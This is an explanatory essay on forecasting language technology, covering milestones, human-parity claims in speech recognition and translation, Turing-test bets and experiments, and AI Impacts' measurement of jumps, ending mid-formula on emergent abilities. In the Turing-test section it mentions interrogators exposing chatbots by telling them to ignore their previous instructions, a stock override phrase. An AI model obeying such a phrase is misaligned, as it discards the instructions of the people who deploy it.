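# Forecasting Language Technology Ten Years Ahead: Milestones, Jumps and the Limits of Prediction

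## Language technology and the argument that jumps defeat ten-year forecasts

Language technology is software that processes, translates, recognises or produces human language, in text or speech. Most people use it daily without calling it that, in search engines, predictive text on phones, automatic subtitles, translation tools, voice assistants and chatbots. *Strategic Research, Innovation and Implementation Agenda for Digital Language Equality in Europe* (Rehm and Way) divides its applications into machine translation, speech processing, text analysis, information extraction and retrieval, language generation, and interaction between people and computers. For most of the field's history, each of these needed its own system. By the end of 2026, a single kind of system, the language model, can do work in all of them.

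Researchers have made forecasts about language technology since its first demonstrations. In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English by computer, and expected machine translation to be solved within three to five years. In 1966 the ALPAC report, a review for the US government, found that a decade of research had fallen short of such hopes, and funders cut back sharply. Researchers have kept making forecasts, often ten years ahead, and have often been wrong. One explanation is that progress comes in jumps when researchers overcome an obstacle, and nobody knows when they will overcome the next one. If so, extending the present trend for a decade is a waste of effort, however good the data.

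### From hand-written rules to agents

Until the late 1980s, most language systems ran on rules. Linguists wrote dictionaries and grammars, and a program applied them to each sentence. In *Towards a Road Map on Human Language Technology*, Eisele and Ziegler-Eisele (2002) write that a grammar took many person-years of work, that its rules interacted in complex ways, and that moving to a new subject or style of text required specialists again.

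In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers turned to statistical methods, which use large collections of text to estimate how probable a given word or translation is. The Canadian Parliament, which publishes its proceedings in English and French, supplies many sentences with their translations. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, connect the change with the spread of digital text, the example of speech researchers, who had adopted data-driven methods earlier, and government funding for standard tasks on which rival groups could compare their systems. By 2002, programs could mark the grammatical parts of unseen sentences in English financial news. They found more than 90% of those parts, and more than 90% of the parts they marked were correct. These methods still required manual work, but people now annotated example texts for each language and each kind of text instead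 of writing rules.

Neural networks displaced the statistical methods in the early 2010s. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train one by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Unlike the parameters of a statistical model, which experts could explain one by one, those of a neural network have no individual meaning.

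Around 2018–19 the field switched methods again, to the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google had introduced in 2017 for translation. It processes all parts of a text at once instead of word by word, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Developers could therefore train larger networks on more text in the same amount of time.

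Pretraining, which spread together with the transformer, relies on language models. A language model uses the words so far to assign every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "When the boy received a birthday gift from his friends, he felt", a good model gives "happy" a much higher probability than "angry", which requires more than grammar. Any text can serve as training material, because each word is the correct prediction from the words before it. In pretraining, developers train a network on this prediction task with an enormous amount of text. They then tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as answering questions about a paragraph. As models grew, tuning became unnecessary for many jobs. A user could write "Translate this sentence into French", and the model would continue with the translation.

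In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, and within a few months it reportedly had more than 100 million users. Developers have since built agents, in which a language model operates a computer, writes and runs code, and carries out long tasks without a person directing each step.

### Scores and computing power

A forecast of language technology needs a measurable quantity, usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. The tasks have to be new to the system. Serrano and colleagues compare a system that has already seen them to a student who gets the exam a few weeks early. A high mark then no longer shows that the student learned anything.

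In speech recognition the standard measure is the word error rate. Take a correct transcript of N words and count the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D) and wrongly added (I). Then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recognition system that transcribes "the cat sat on the mat" as "the cat sat on a mat" gets one word in six wrong, an error rate of about 17%. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) recounts how neural networks lowered the error rate so much between 2010 and 2020 that machines beat professional transcribers on the two most studied benchmarks. Yet people still understood speech better than machines did in most settings. The benchmark scores no longer reflected how well machines understood speech in general, so a forecaster who predicted the scores correctly would still have misjudged the technology.

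Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measures effort rather than ability. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had over a billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, while training sets grew from millions of words to trillions within a few years. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, its largest training run up to then. Compute depends not only on the number of chips but also on how fast they run and for how long.

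### Language systems at the end of 2026

The greeting in that headline came from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who told reporters that Astra might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. AGI has no agreed test, as Serrano and colleagues pointed out in 2023, so the announcement cannot settle old forecasts, and specific achievements are more useful for judging them.

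OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and helped solve open problems in the subject. Astra scored lower on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, reaching 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes a task. OpenAI also reports that in the first days after the launch, businesses were using Astra to find discrepancies in financial statements and to produce slide decks.

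Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came two months later. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse so that anyone can use it. Before release, the model helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also produced complete designs for three electronic devices, all of which worked, and settled two open questions about black holes. In 30 hours it put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads and $40 for every million it writes.

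None of these feats is a language task in the older sense. In 2002 Eisele and Ziegler-Eisele wrote that computers could answer "what" questions, such as what the capital of China is, without much trouble, but normally failed at "why" questions unless somebody had already written the answer down. By 2023 users simply asked a general model to translate, summarise and answer questions.

Old forecasts are harder to judge because a forecaster may have been right that a task would become possible but wrong about the kind of system that would do it. For example, Bernsen (2002), in *Speech-Related Technologies*, gave separate dates for written chat translation, meeting summarisation and spoken car navigation, as if each would be its own product.

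### The argument

Braun (2024), writing about machine learning in practice, puts the case against long forecasts briefly. Technology "makes hard to predict jumps", with steadier and more predictable improvement in between, and a promise for "the next 10 years" really means that many pieces are missing and success would take luck. Applied to language technology and written out in full, the argument runs:

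1. Much of the progress comes in jumps, meaning gains well above what the earlier trend implied.
2. Jumps follow the reaching of milestones.
3. Nobody can foresee the dates of those milestones well.
4. Ten years is long enough to contain at least one.

Therefore, running today's trend forward ten years will miss by a wide margin, and nobody can know beforehand how wide.

All four premises are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. Premise 1 would be false if yearly measurements showed gains that stayed close to the earlier rate. Bernsen suspected something similar after drawing up a ten-year timeline for speech technology. He wrote that what people later see as a new step forward consists of many smaller steps too slight to list, such as better recognition in difficult noise or of people who speak badly. This was an impression he formed while listing advances, not a measurement,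 but it is a clear alternative to premise 1.

Premise 2 depends on what counts as a milestone. Here, a milestone is a stated condition that a technology either has or has not met by a given date. The premise is false if jumps occur without a milestone before them, or if milestones are met and the trend doesn't change. Choosing milestones after seeing the jumps would make the premise trivially true, because anyone can find some event shortly before a jump and call it the milestone. A fair test therefore requires choosing the milestones without looking at the jumps.

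Researchers' own recollections support the argument on foresight. Serrano and colleagues recall that most researchers anticipated neither the move to neural networks nor the move to transformers and pretraining, and that both met scepticism. In the 2000s neural networks were still marginal in the field. Just before the transformer appeared, a quite different kind of network was in use everywhere, and few people talked of replacing it. But these were changes in how people build systems. A forecaster could miss all of them and still predict fairly well when systems would reach a given capability, such as a particular word error rate, provided that new methods kept arriving at about the rate needed to sustain the old trend. Premise 3 would be doubtful if people had recorded predicted dates for the relevant milestones beforehand and had been right to within a year or two more often than chance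 would explain.

If jumps arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that ten years contain at least one is 1 − e^(−10λ). That chance is 86% with a jump every five years on average, and 39% with one every twenty years. Premise 4 therefore depends on the rate, and a long record with few jumps would refute it. The changes of method suggest that the rate has varied. More than a decade passed between the statistical turn and the arrival of neural networks, but well under a decade passed between neural networks and the transformer. The years from 2000 to 2010, for which Bernsen was forecasting, contain no such change.

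Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the jumps are few and large. A trend fitted to a long record already includes the average contribution of past jumps, so the forecast error comes from departures from that average. If jumps are equal in size and average μ per decade, the typical departure is 1/√μ of the average contribution. That is 71% for two jumps a decade and 14% for fifty. Bernsen's many small steps would be nearer to the second case, in which the trend line forecasts tolerably well.

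A failed forecast also does not prove that a jump took place. Hannun attributes the progress of speech recognition from 2010 to 2020 to exponential growth in computing power and data. A forecaster who draws an optimistic straight line from the present will at first predict too much and later, as the exponential curve overtakes the line, too little. That forecaster misses badly over ten years even though nothing has jumped. Confirming the argument therefore requires examining the shape of progress between the forecast and its target date, not just counting misses.

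The argument is against trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. There are three main alternatives. A roadmap is a plan, usually by a research community, that puts expected milestones in chronological order. Busemann and Uszkoreit, in *Predicting the Future*, also link each milestone to those it enables or supports. Surveys and forecasting contests collect dates, probabilities or expected scores from experts or practised forecasters. Step models treat progress as a series of milestones, with a range of possible waiting times before each and sometimes a new pace after it.

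Premise 3 also applies to these alternatives. If nobody can foresee the dates of the milestones that matter, a roadmap is no more reliable than a trend line, and neither is a panel of experts who answer with dates. People who build step models accept premises 1 and 2 and respond to premise 3 by giving a range of dates instead of a single one. Their margin of error may be just as wide, but they can state it in advance, provided the range is right.

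## What a milestone is and how to tell that it has been reached

Roadmaps, surveys and step models all use milestones, and the argument that jumps defeat ten-year forecasts depends on them too. For a milestone to be useful, it must have a yes-or-no answer to whether it has been reached by a given date. "Better machine translation" does not qualify, because translation programs have been improving for decades. "Professional translators find a computer's version of a news article as good as a colleague's" is closer, but people could still disagree about which translators and articles to use and how to judge whether the versions are equally good. Such disagreements can move a milestone's date by years, which can change whether a forecast was right.

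### Capability, adoption and method milestones

A capability milestone is about what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the dates that 296 machine-learning researchers gave for a list of such milestones, including a system that transcribes speech in a variety of accents and in a noisy place as well as a typical person can. An adoption milestone, such as ChatGPT's first 100 million users, is about how widely people use a system. A method milestone is about how people build systems. For example, neural networks had become the standard way to build translation systems by 2018, as Läubli, Sennrich and Volk note in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018).

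A technology can pass a capability milestone long before the matching adoption milestone, because a single demonstration is enough for the first, while adoption requires a product cheap, fast and reliable enough for many people to choose it. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) compared a Microsoft research system with the translator Microsoft offered the public in October 2017. Raters gave the research system an average of 69.0 points out of 100 and the public one 56.0. The research system generated eight candidate translations of each sentence from each of nine separately trained models and picked the best. That much computation is affordable in an experiment but presumably not in a free service with millions of users.

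Adoption can also come before capability. Millions of people were already using online translators in 2018, even though those were the worst systems in Microsoft's test, because a free, instant translation is useful when the alternative is none. Usage figures are therefore poor evidence of capability, and a survey has to specify whether a milestone refers to capability or adoption. In one survey item, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would handle telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more. A bank could leave such a machine unused for years for legal reasons, or install a worse one because it costs less than staff.

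### Human parity in speech recognition

"Human parity", meaning performance equal to that of people, sounds like a clear condition. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that a Microsoft system had reached it on a standard test from 2000, which uses recordings of American telephone calls. In the Switchboard part of the test, strangers discuss a set topic, and in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The system's word error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers.

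The team got its human error rates from a service that already transcribed Microsoft's recordings every week, with one person typing out the audio and a second listening and correcting. One week the team added the test calls to the usual work without comment, so the figures describe professionals on an ordinary working day. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, which Xiong and colleagues could trace only to a "personal communication". Earlier work on a different set of telephone calls had found rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. On Switchboard, the machine was still well behind people if their error rate is 4%, but far ahead if it is 9.6%. The date of parity therefore depends on how much time and care go into the human transcription.

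Five months later, another team concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that parity was attainable on Switchboard but not yet achieved, and that on CallHome it was a "distant dream". The discrepancy between the published human figures had led the team to commission its own transcriptions of the same test. Nearly all the available training recordings resembled Switchboard, and an unfamiliar style of conversation hurt the machines more than it hurt expert transcribers.

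Both teams also had to score people and machines against a "correct" transcript, which other people had typed. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objective correct version apart from human transcription. Some of the errors counted against each side are therefore probably mistakes in the reference transcript. Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was one word in a thousand, which is too small to mean much when the reference itself is uncertain. It is safer to conclude that the machine was roughly level with working transcribers on these calls than that it had overtaken them.

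### Human parity in translation

Hassan and colleagues defined parity before they claimed it. A system reaches parity on a set of test sentences if its scores from human raters do not differ to a statistically significant degree from the scores of human translations. Bilingual crowd workers (people doing small paid tasks online) saw a Chinese sentence with an English version and used a slider from 0 to 100 to mark how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The average scores were:

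| Source of the English version | Score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's research system | 69.0 |
| Human translators working from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting the output of Google Translate | 67.3 |
| Sogou's system, the best in a 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| The contest's official human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The research system tied with the people who had translated from scratch. But Sogou's older system tied with the official human translation, so by the same definition it had already reached parity with that translation. Hassan and colleagues had good reason to prefer the better translation, because the official one was known to contain errors. Still, the test included three sets of human translations, and the choice of set alone could put the milestone in the previous year.

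The threshold is also weaker than it sounds, because a small test can fail to detect a real difference. Suppose raters choose n times between a human and a machine translation. If they have no real preference, the share of choices for the human version will fall within about 1/√n of one half in 95% of tests. With 100 choices that margin is 10 percentage points either way, so a real preference of 55 to 45 for the human would usually go unnoticed, whereas with 2,500 choices the margin is 2 points and the same preference would be obvious. Hassan and colleagues collected at least 1,827 ratings per system to guard against this problem, and repeated the test on other sentences.

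Läubli and colleagues then took the same machine and human translations and changed how people judged them. They hired professional translators, who chose the better of two versions, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole news articles. The translators judged accuracy with the Chinese text in front of them. Others, who saw only the English, judged which version was better English. Leaving out ties, they preferred the human translation this often:

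| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The professionals, like the crowd workers, found no significant difference in accuracy between the human and machine translations of single sentences. In the other three comparisons, they significantly preferred the human translation. In one article, the human translator always called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine gave it three different names. Nobody could notice this inconsistency from one sentence.

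The preference was not overwhelming. The machine won 74 of the 178 decided comparisons of articles for accuracy, and the translators agreed only weakly with one another. Läubli and colleagues were also testing a different claim from the Microsoft team's, and did not accuse the team of a mistake. But people who need a translation mostly read whole documents, so the test by Läubli and colleagues is closer to what most readers would mean by "as good as a human".

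The machine in both tests translated each sentence without seeing the sentences around it. The general language models used for translation in 2025–2026 can process a whole article before translating it, so they can keep a name the same throughout. This largely removes the main cause that Läubli and colleagues suggested for the human advantage, so their 2018 result is a poor guide to current systems. The tie that Hassan and colleagues found is also a poor guide, because they claimed it only for Chinese–English news and warned that quality varies with the language pair, the subject and the amount of training data. Establishing parity in 2026 requires separate tests for each language pair and kind of text, with whole documents and professional judges.

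### The Turing test and the bet on 2029

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the test by 2029. Turing had left most of the details open, so the two men wrote their own rules and published them as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

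A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge spends two hours chatting with each foil and two with the computer, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

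A session includes at least three trials, but the general rules do not state how many of them the computer must win. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils at all, it would meet the ranking condition in about half the trials, or somewhat more because ties count in its favour. If the trials were independent and its chance in each were 50%, it would have an 88% chance of winning at least one of three and a 13% chance of winning all three. The committee's choice of how many wins to require could therefore decide the bet.

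Researchers have run easier versions of the Turing test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games and real people to be human in 66%. Whether GPT-4 passed depends on whether the threshold is 30%, 50% or the 66% rate for real people.

Jones and Bergen's later experiments put a human and a machine side by side, as Turing had suggested. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports two studies with five-minute games, first released in 2025, and a newer one with fifteen-minute games. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen and then picked the human, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person would be picked half the time. The five-minute studies covered 1,023 games with students and paid online participants. When the models were told to play an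 introverted young person who used slang, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. With only minimal instructions, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, which shows that they were not just guessing.

In the fifteen-minute study, they picked the newer GPT-5 in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Longer conversations may have helped them a little, since LLaMa's rate among paid online participants had been 65% with the five-minute limit. But chance could explain a fall of that size, and we can't tell from either result what would happen after two hours.

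The bet's committee could also choose better judges. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that a machine that fools many ordinary people might not fool a trained judge. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that people with more knowledge and practice were more accurate, but in the experiments published in 2026, people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. The most accurate interrogators in the five-minute studies typed nonsense or used known tricks, such as telling the machine to ignore its previous instructions. Few people tried this, but an expert probably would. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work.

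The bet's terms have therefore not been met, and there is no public record of a session held under them by December 2026. Barnett (2020) posted the question on the forecasting website Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and forecasters there have put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85%. Another question on the site, about a long test with informed and adversarial judges, had a median date in May 2029. The published experiments make a pass plausible, but settling the bet requires a session held under its terms.

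### Milestones that nobody tests

Both sides of a bet want to know whether a milestone has been reached, but nobody has a reason to test most of the milestones in a survey. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues list milestones that language models might already have met by 2022, including writing a history essay that would earn a high grade, answering simple factual questions better than a person, and reading a text aloud like a voice actor. As far as they knew, nobody had tried recent models on these exact tasks. Few people in 2026 would doubt that a language model can write the essay, but it is probably no longer possible to establish when one first could.

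Another item required a computer to beat the best human players at *Angry Birds*, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. No computer had done it by 2022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task may have been possible but that no large company had made the effort, since university groups with modest computing power had won the annual competition in most years. The competition's organisers thought current methods were unsuited to the game. Until someone makes a serious attempt, both explanations fit the result.

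Survey designers have tried two definitions of when a milestone is reached. A 2016 survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. This makes the date independent of anyone's interest in the task, but somebody has to guess what a laboratory could have done. In their 2019 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". That is much easier to check, but researchers had to predict whether anyone would choose to do the task as well as whether machines could do it. The change also made the two surveys hard to compare, because a later date in the second could mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about the technology, or only that they had allowed time for someone to carry out the task and publish the result.

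### What a usable milestone needs

A usable milestone specifies a task, a comparison group, a threshold, a budget and a judge. The survey's translation item lacks some of these. It calls for translation of most types of text in most popular languages, as good as that of a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. This specifies the task and the comparison group, and the group is easy to match, since Hassan and colleagues had already reported beating non-professional translators on Chinese news. But the threshold is unclear, because "as good as" could mean a tie on single sentences or on whole documents, and the item doesn't specify a judge.

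The item also doesn't limit how much computing power a system may use. Without a limit, a system that pools nine models counts the same as one that runs on a phone, although only the second would soon change how people work. The item should also specify how much time the people involved have, because human transcribers make fewer errors when they have more time, and a judge can learn more about a chatbot in two hours than in five minutes.

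A strict version of the forecast "A computer will pass the Turing test" would be: "By the end of 2029, a computer that costs no more than $1,000 a trial to run will pass at least two of three trials. In each trial, three experienced interviewers each chat with it by text for two hours. It passes if it convinces two of them that it is human and the interviewers rank it at least level with two of three human foils. An independent committee must confirm the result." The cost limit and the number of trials are additions to the terms of the bet. A forecaster could choose others, but must choose them before the test.

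A loose version of the Turing test requires a computer to fool more than 30% of judges in five-minute chats. A program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014, and the Daily Dot reported the University of Reading's announcement that a computer had passed the test for the first time. Kurzweil stood to win a $20,000 bet, but he found the program lacking. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

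| What counts as a pass | First reported pass |
|---|---|
| Fooling more than 30% of judges in five-minute chats | 2014 |
| Being picked over a real person at least half the time, after five minutes | 2025 |
| The same, after fifteen minutes | 2026 |
| Two-hour interviews under the rules of the 2002 bet | None by December 2026 |

The loosest and strictest wordings already give dates more than twelve years apart. A 2004 prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test within ten years was right by the Reading organisers' standard and wrong by Kurzweil and Kapor's, however well the forecaster understood the technology.

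## What a jump is and whether language technology has had any

The argument against ten-year forecasts rests on the assumption that much of the progress in language technology comes in jumps. Almost any record of progress looks uneven up close, so testing this assumption requires measuring how uneven the progress is. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, measures jumps in years, which allows comparisons between technologies as different as ships and chess programs.

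### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a formula for how far a jump is ahead of the earlier trend. Let y₀ be the previous measurement, made in year t₀, and y₁ the new one, made in year t₁. Let r be the average yearly progress up to t₀. Then

size of jump in years = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

The size of a jump is the time the new progress would have taken at the old rate, minus the time it actually took. Suppose a benchmark score has risen 2 points a year and then gains 14 points in one year. The jump is 14/2 − 1 = 6 years. In AI Impacts' own example, a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

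The group's researchers judge by eye whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and in which year it began. For an exponential trend, they apply the same formula to the logarithm of y. They record a jump only if it amounts to at least ten years, and call it large if it reaches a hundred. They call it robust if the new point clearly departs from an established trend. A jump of decades ahead of a very messy trend isn't robust, because nobody could have drawn that trend with confidence.

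The 14-point gain is too small for AI Impacts to record, but six years of extra progress matters a great deal in a ten-year forecast. Benchmarks also leave little room for bigger jumps because they have a maximum score. If a score is 60 out of 100 and has been rising 5 points a year, even a perfect result next year would be a jump of only 7 years. A search for jumps of ten years or more will therefore miss much of the uneven progress that could make a forecast of language technology wrong.

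### Patterns that resemble jumps

The scores in this table are invented. All four start at 20 and reach 26 or 27 in year 3.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Change of pace | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 | 46 |
| Exponential growth | 20 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 39 | 43 |
| S-curve | 20 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 33 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 47 |

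A forecaster in year 3 who expected scores to keep rising by 2 points a year would have predicted about 36 for year 8. The actual scores are between 43 and 48, so the forecast is much too low in every row, although only one row contains a jump.

A change of pace is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In the table, the rate doubles from 2 to 4 points a year, which never produces a jump of more than one year. But the effect keeps growing, and by year 10 this score would overtake the one that jumped. In a real example, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164 around the time of the first jet-propelled vehicle, yet AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more against the linear trend across all records.

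Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, here 10%, so the yearly gains get bigger without any underlying change. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens out near a ceiling, as benchmark scores often do. With yearly measurements, the largest jump on this S-curve is 2.5 years. If researchers had measured it only in years 0, 2 and 6, they would have seen a rate of 1.5 points a year, followed by a gain of 21 points in four years, which is a jump of 10 years. Gaps between measurements can therefore create a jump. This is a serious problem for language models because developers train few of the largest ones.

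Sometimes there is no earlier rate of progress to compare a result with. In Microsoft's 2018 translation test, raters scored the company's new system 6.7 points above the best system from the previous year's contest. This might have been a jump or an ordinary year's progress. AI Impacts does not calculate the size of a jump without at least two earlier data points.

### How the choice of scale changes the size of a jump

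Suppose a speech recognition system has word error rates of 20%, 18%, 16% and 14% in successive years, and then 7%. The size of the jump depends on how we express the progress:

| Scale | Earlier progress per year | Progress in the last year | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2 | 7 | 2.5 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.119 | 0.693 | 4.8 years |
| Words per error | 0.71 | 7.1 | 9 years |

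All three scales are reasonable. The error rate suits someone who corrects transcripts by hand, since the work depends on the number of errors. Words per error is better for someone who wants long passages without a mistake. The logarithm suits a technology that removes a constant share of its remaining errors each year. A forecaster could pick the scale on which the earlier record is closest to a straight line, but four points are rarely enough to tell.

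AI Impacts tried all three on AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to adopt such networks. AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead of the trend on any of them, though that trend covered only two years.

Ships are a more extreme case. The SS Great Eastern, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially. Measured against a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper and steeper as it approaches a fixed date, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early, and every jump in the warship record disappears.

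### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the formula to 38 trends in 21 areas. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. They then pursued the cases that looked promising and had data.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
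|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Ten years or more, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Fewer than a quarter of the jumps are robust. The 14 in the last row came from ten events, since one event can affect several trends. AI Impacts lists the events as the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a new superconductor.

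Even a robust jump may apply only to a narrow measure. The first transatlantic cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the time needed to send a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for texts longer than about 1,400 words.

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a large and robust jump. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. However, some of the trends covered such short periods that the researchers may have missed jumps outside them.

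The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which is about a 1% chance of one per decade. That rate may be too low for modern technology, because some of the records go back thousands of years and most of the jumps happened after 1800. It also leaves out the smaller jumps that would upset a ten-year forecast.

None of the 38 trends is about language technology. The closest are image recognition and computer chess, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. Chess ratings rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that *I. The search for discontinuities*, an essay on the same project, singles out a program that was only four years ahead of the trend.

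Jumps were also more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Word error rates and translation ratings are closer to what AI Impacts calls performance proxies, which roughly capture the purpose of a technology. The study's six product trends of this kind had two jumps in total, neither of them large. This is weak evidence that jumps of a century are unlikely in the main measures of language technology.

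Fifteen trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

The transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did so in 1919, it was around four times as fast as the best liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once. Someone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump. Some researchers think sudden improvements in language models have a similar explanation.

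### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some amount of compute and then rises well above chance. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

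GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much did substantially better.

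Researchers can misjudge why a model of a given size fails at a task. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested that the model's design or training task might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute.

These graphs have compute on the horizontal axis instead of time, so a rise that looks vertical may take several years if compute grows slowly. The amount of compute needed to perform a task can also fall. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

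Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If the score had kept rising by the same number of percentage points with each doubling of model size, reaching 80% would have taken almost eight more doublings than it did. On a logarithmic scale, however, progress slowed, because the score grew eightfold over the first doubling and only tenfold over the next three and three-quarter doublings.

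Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests to which many researchers contributed. Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, proposed two measures of how a score changes as models grow. Let R be the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the worst belongs to a larger model than the best. The steps are the differences between each model and the next larger one. Then

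breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

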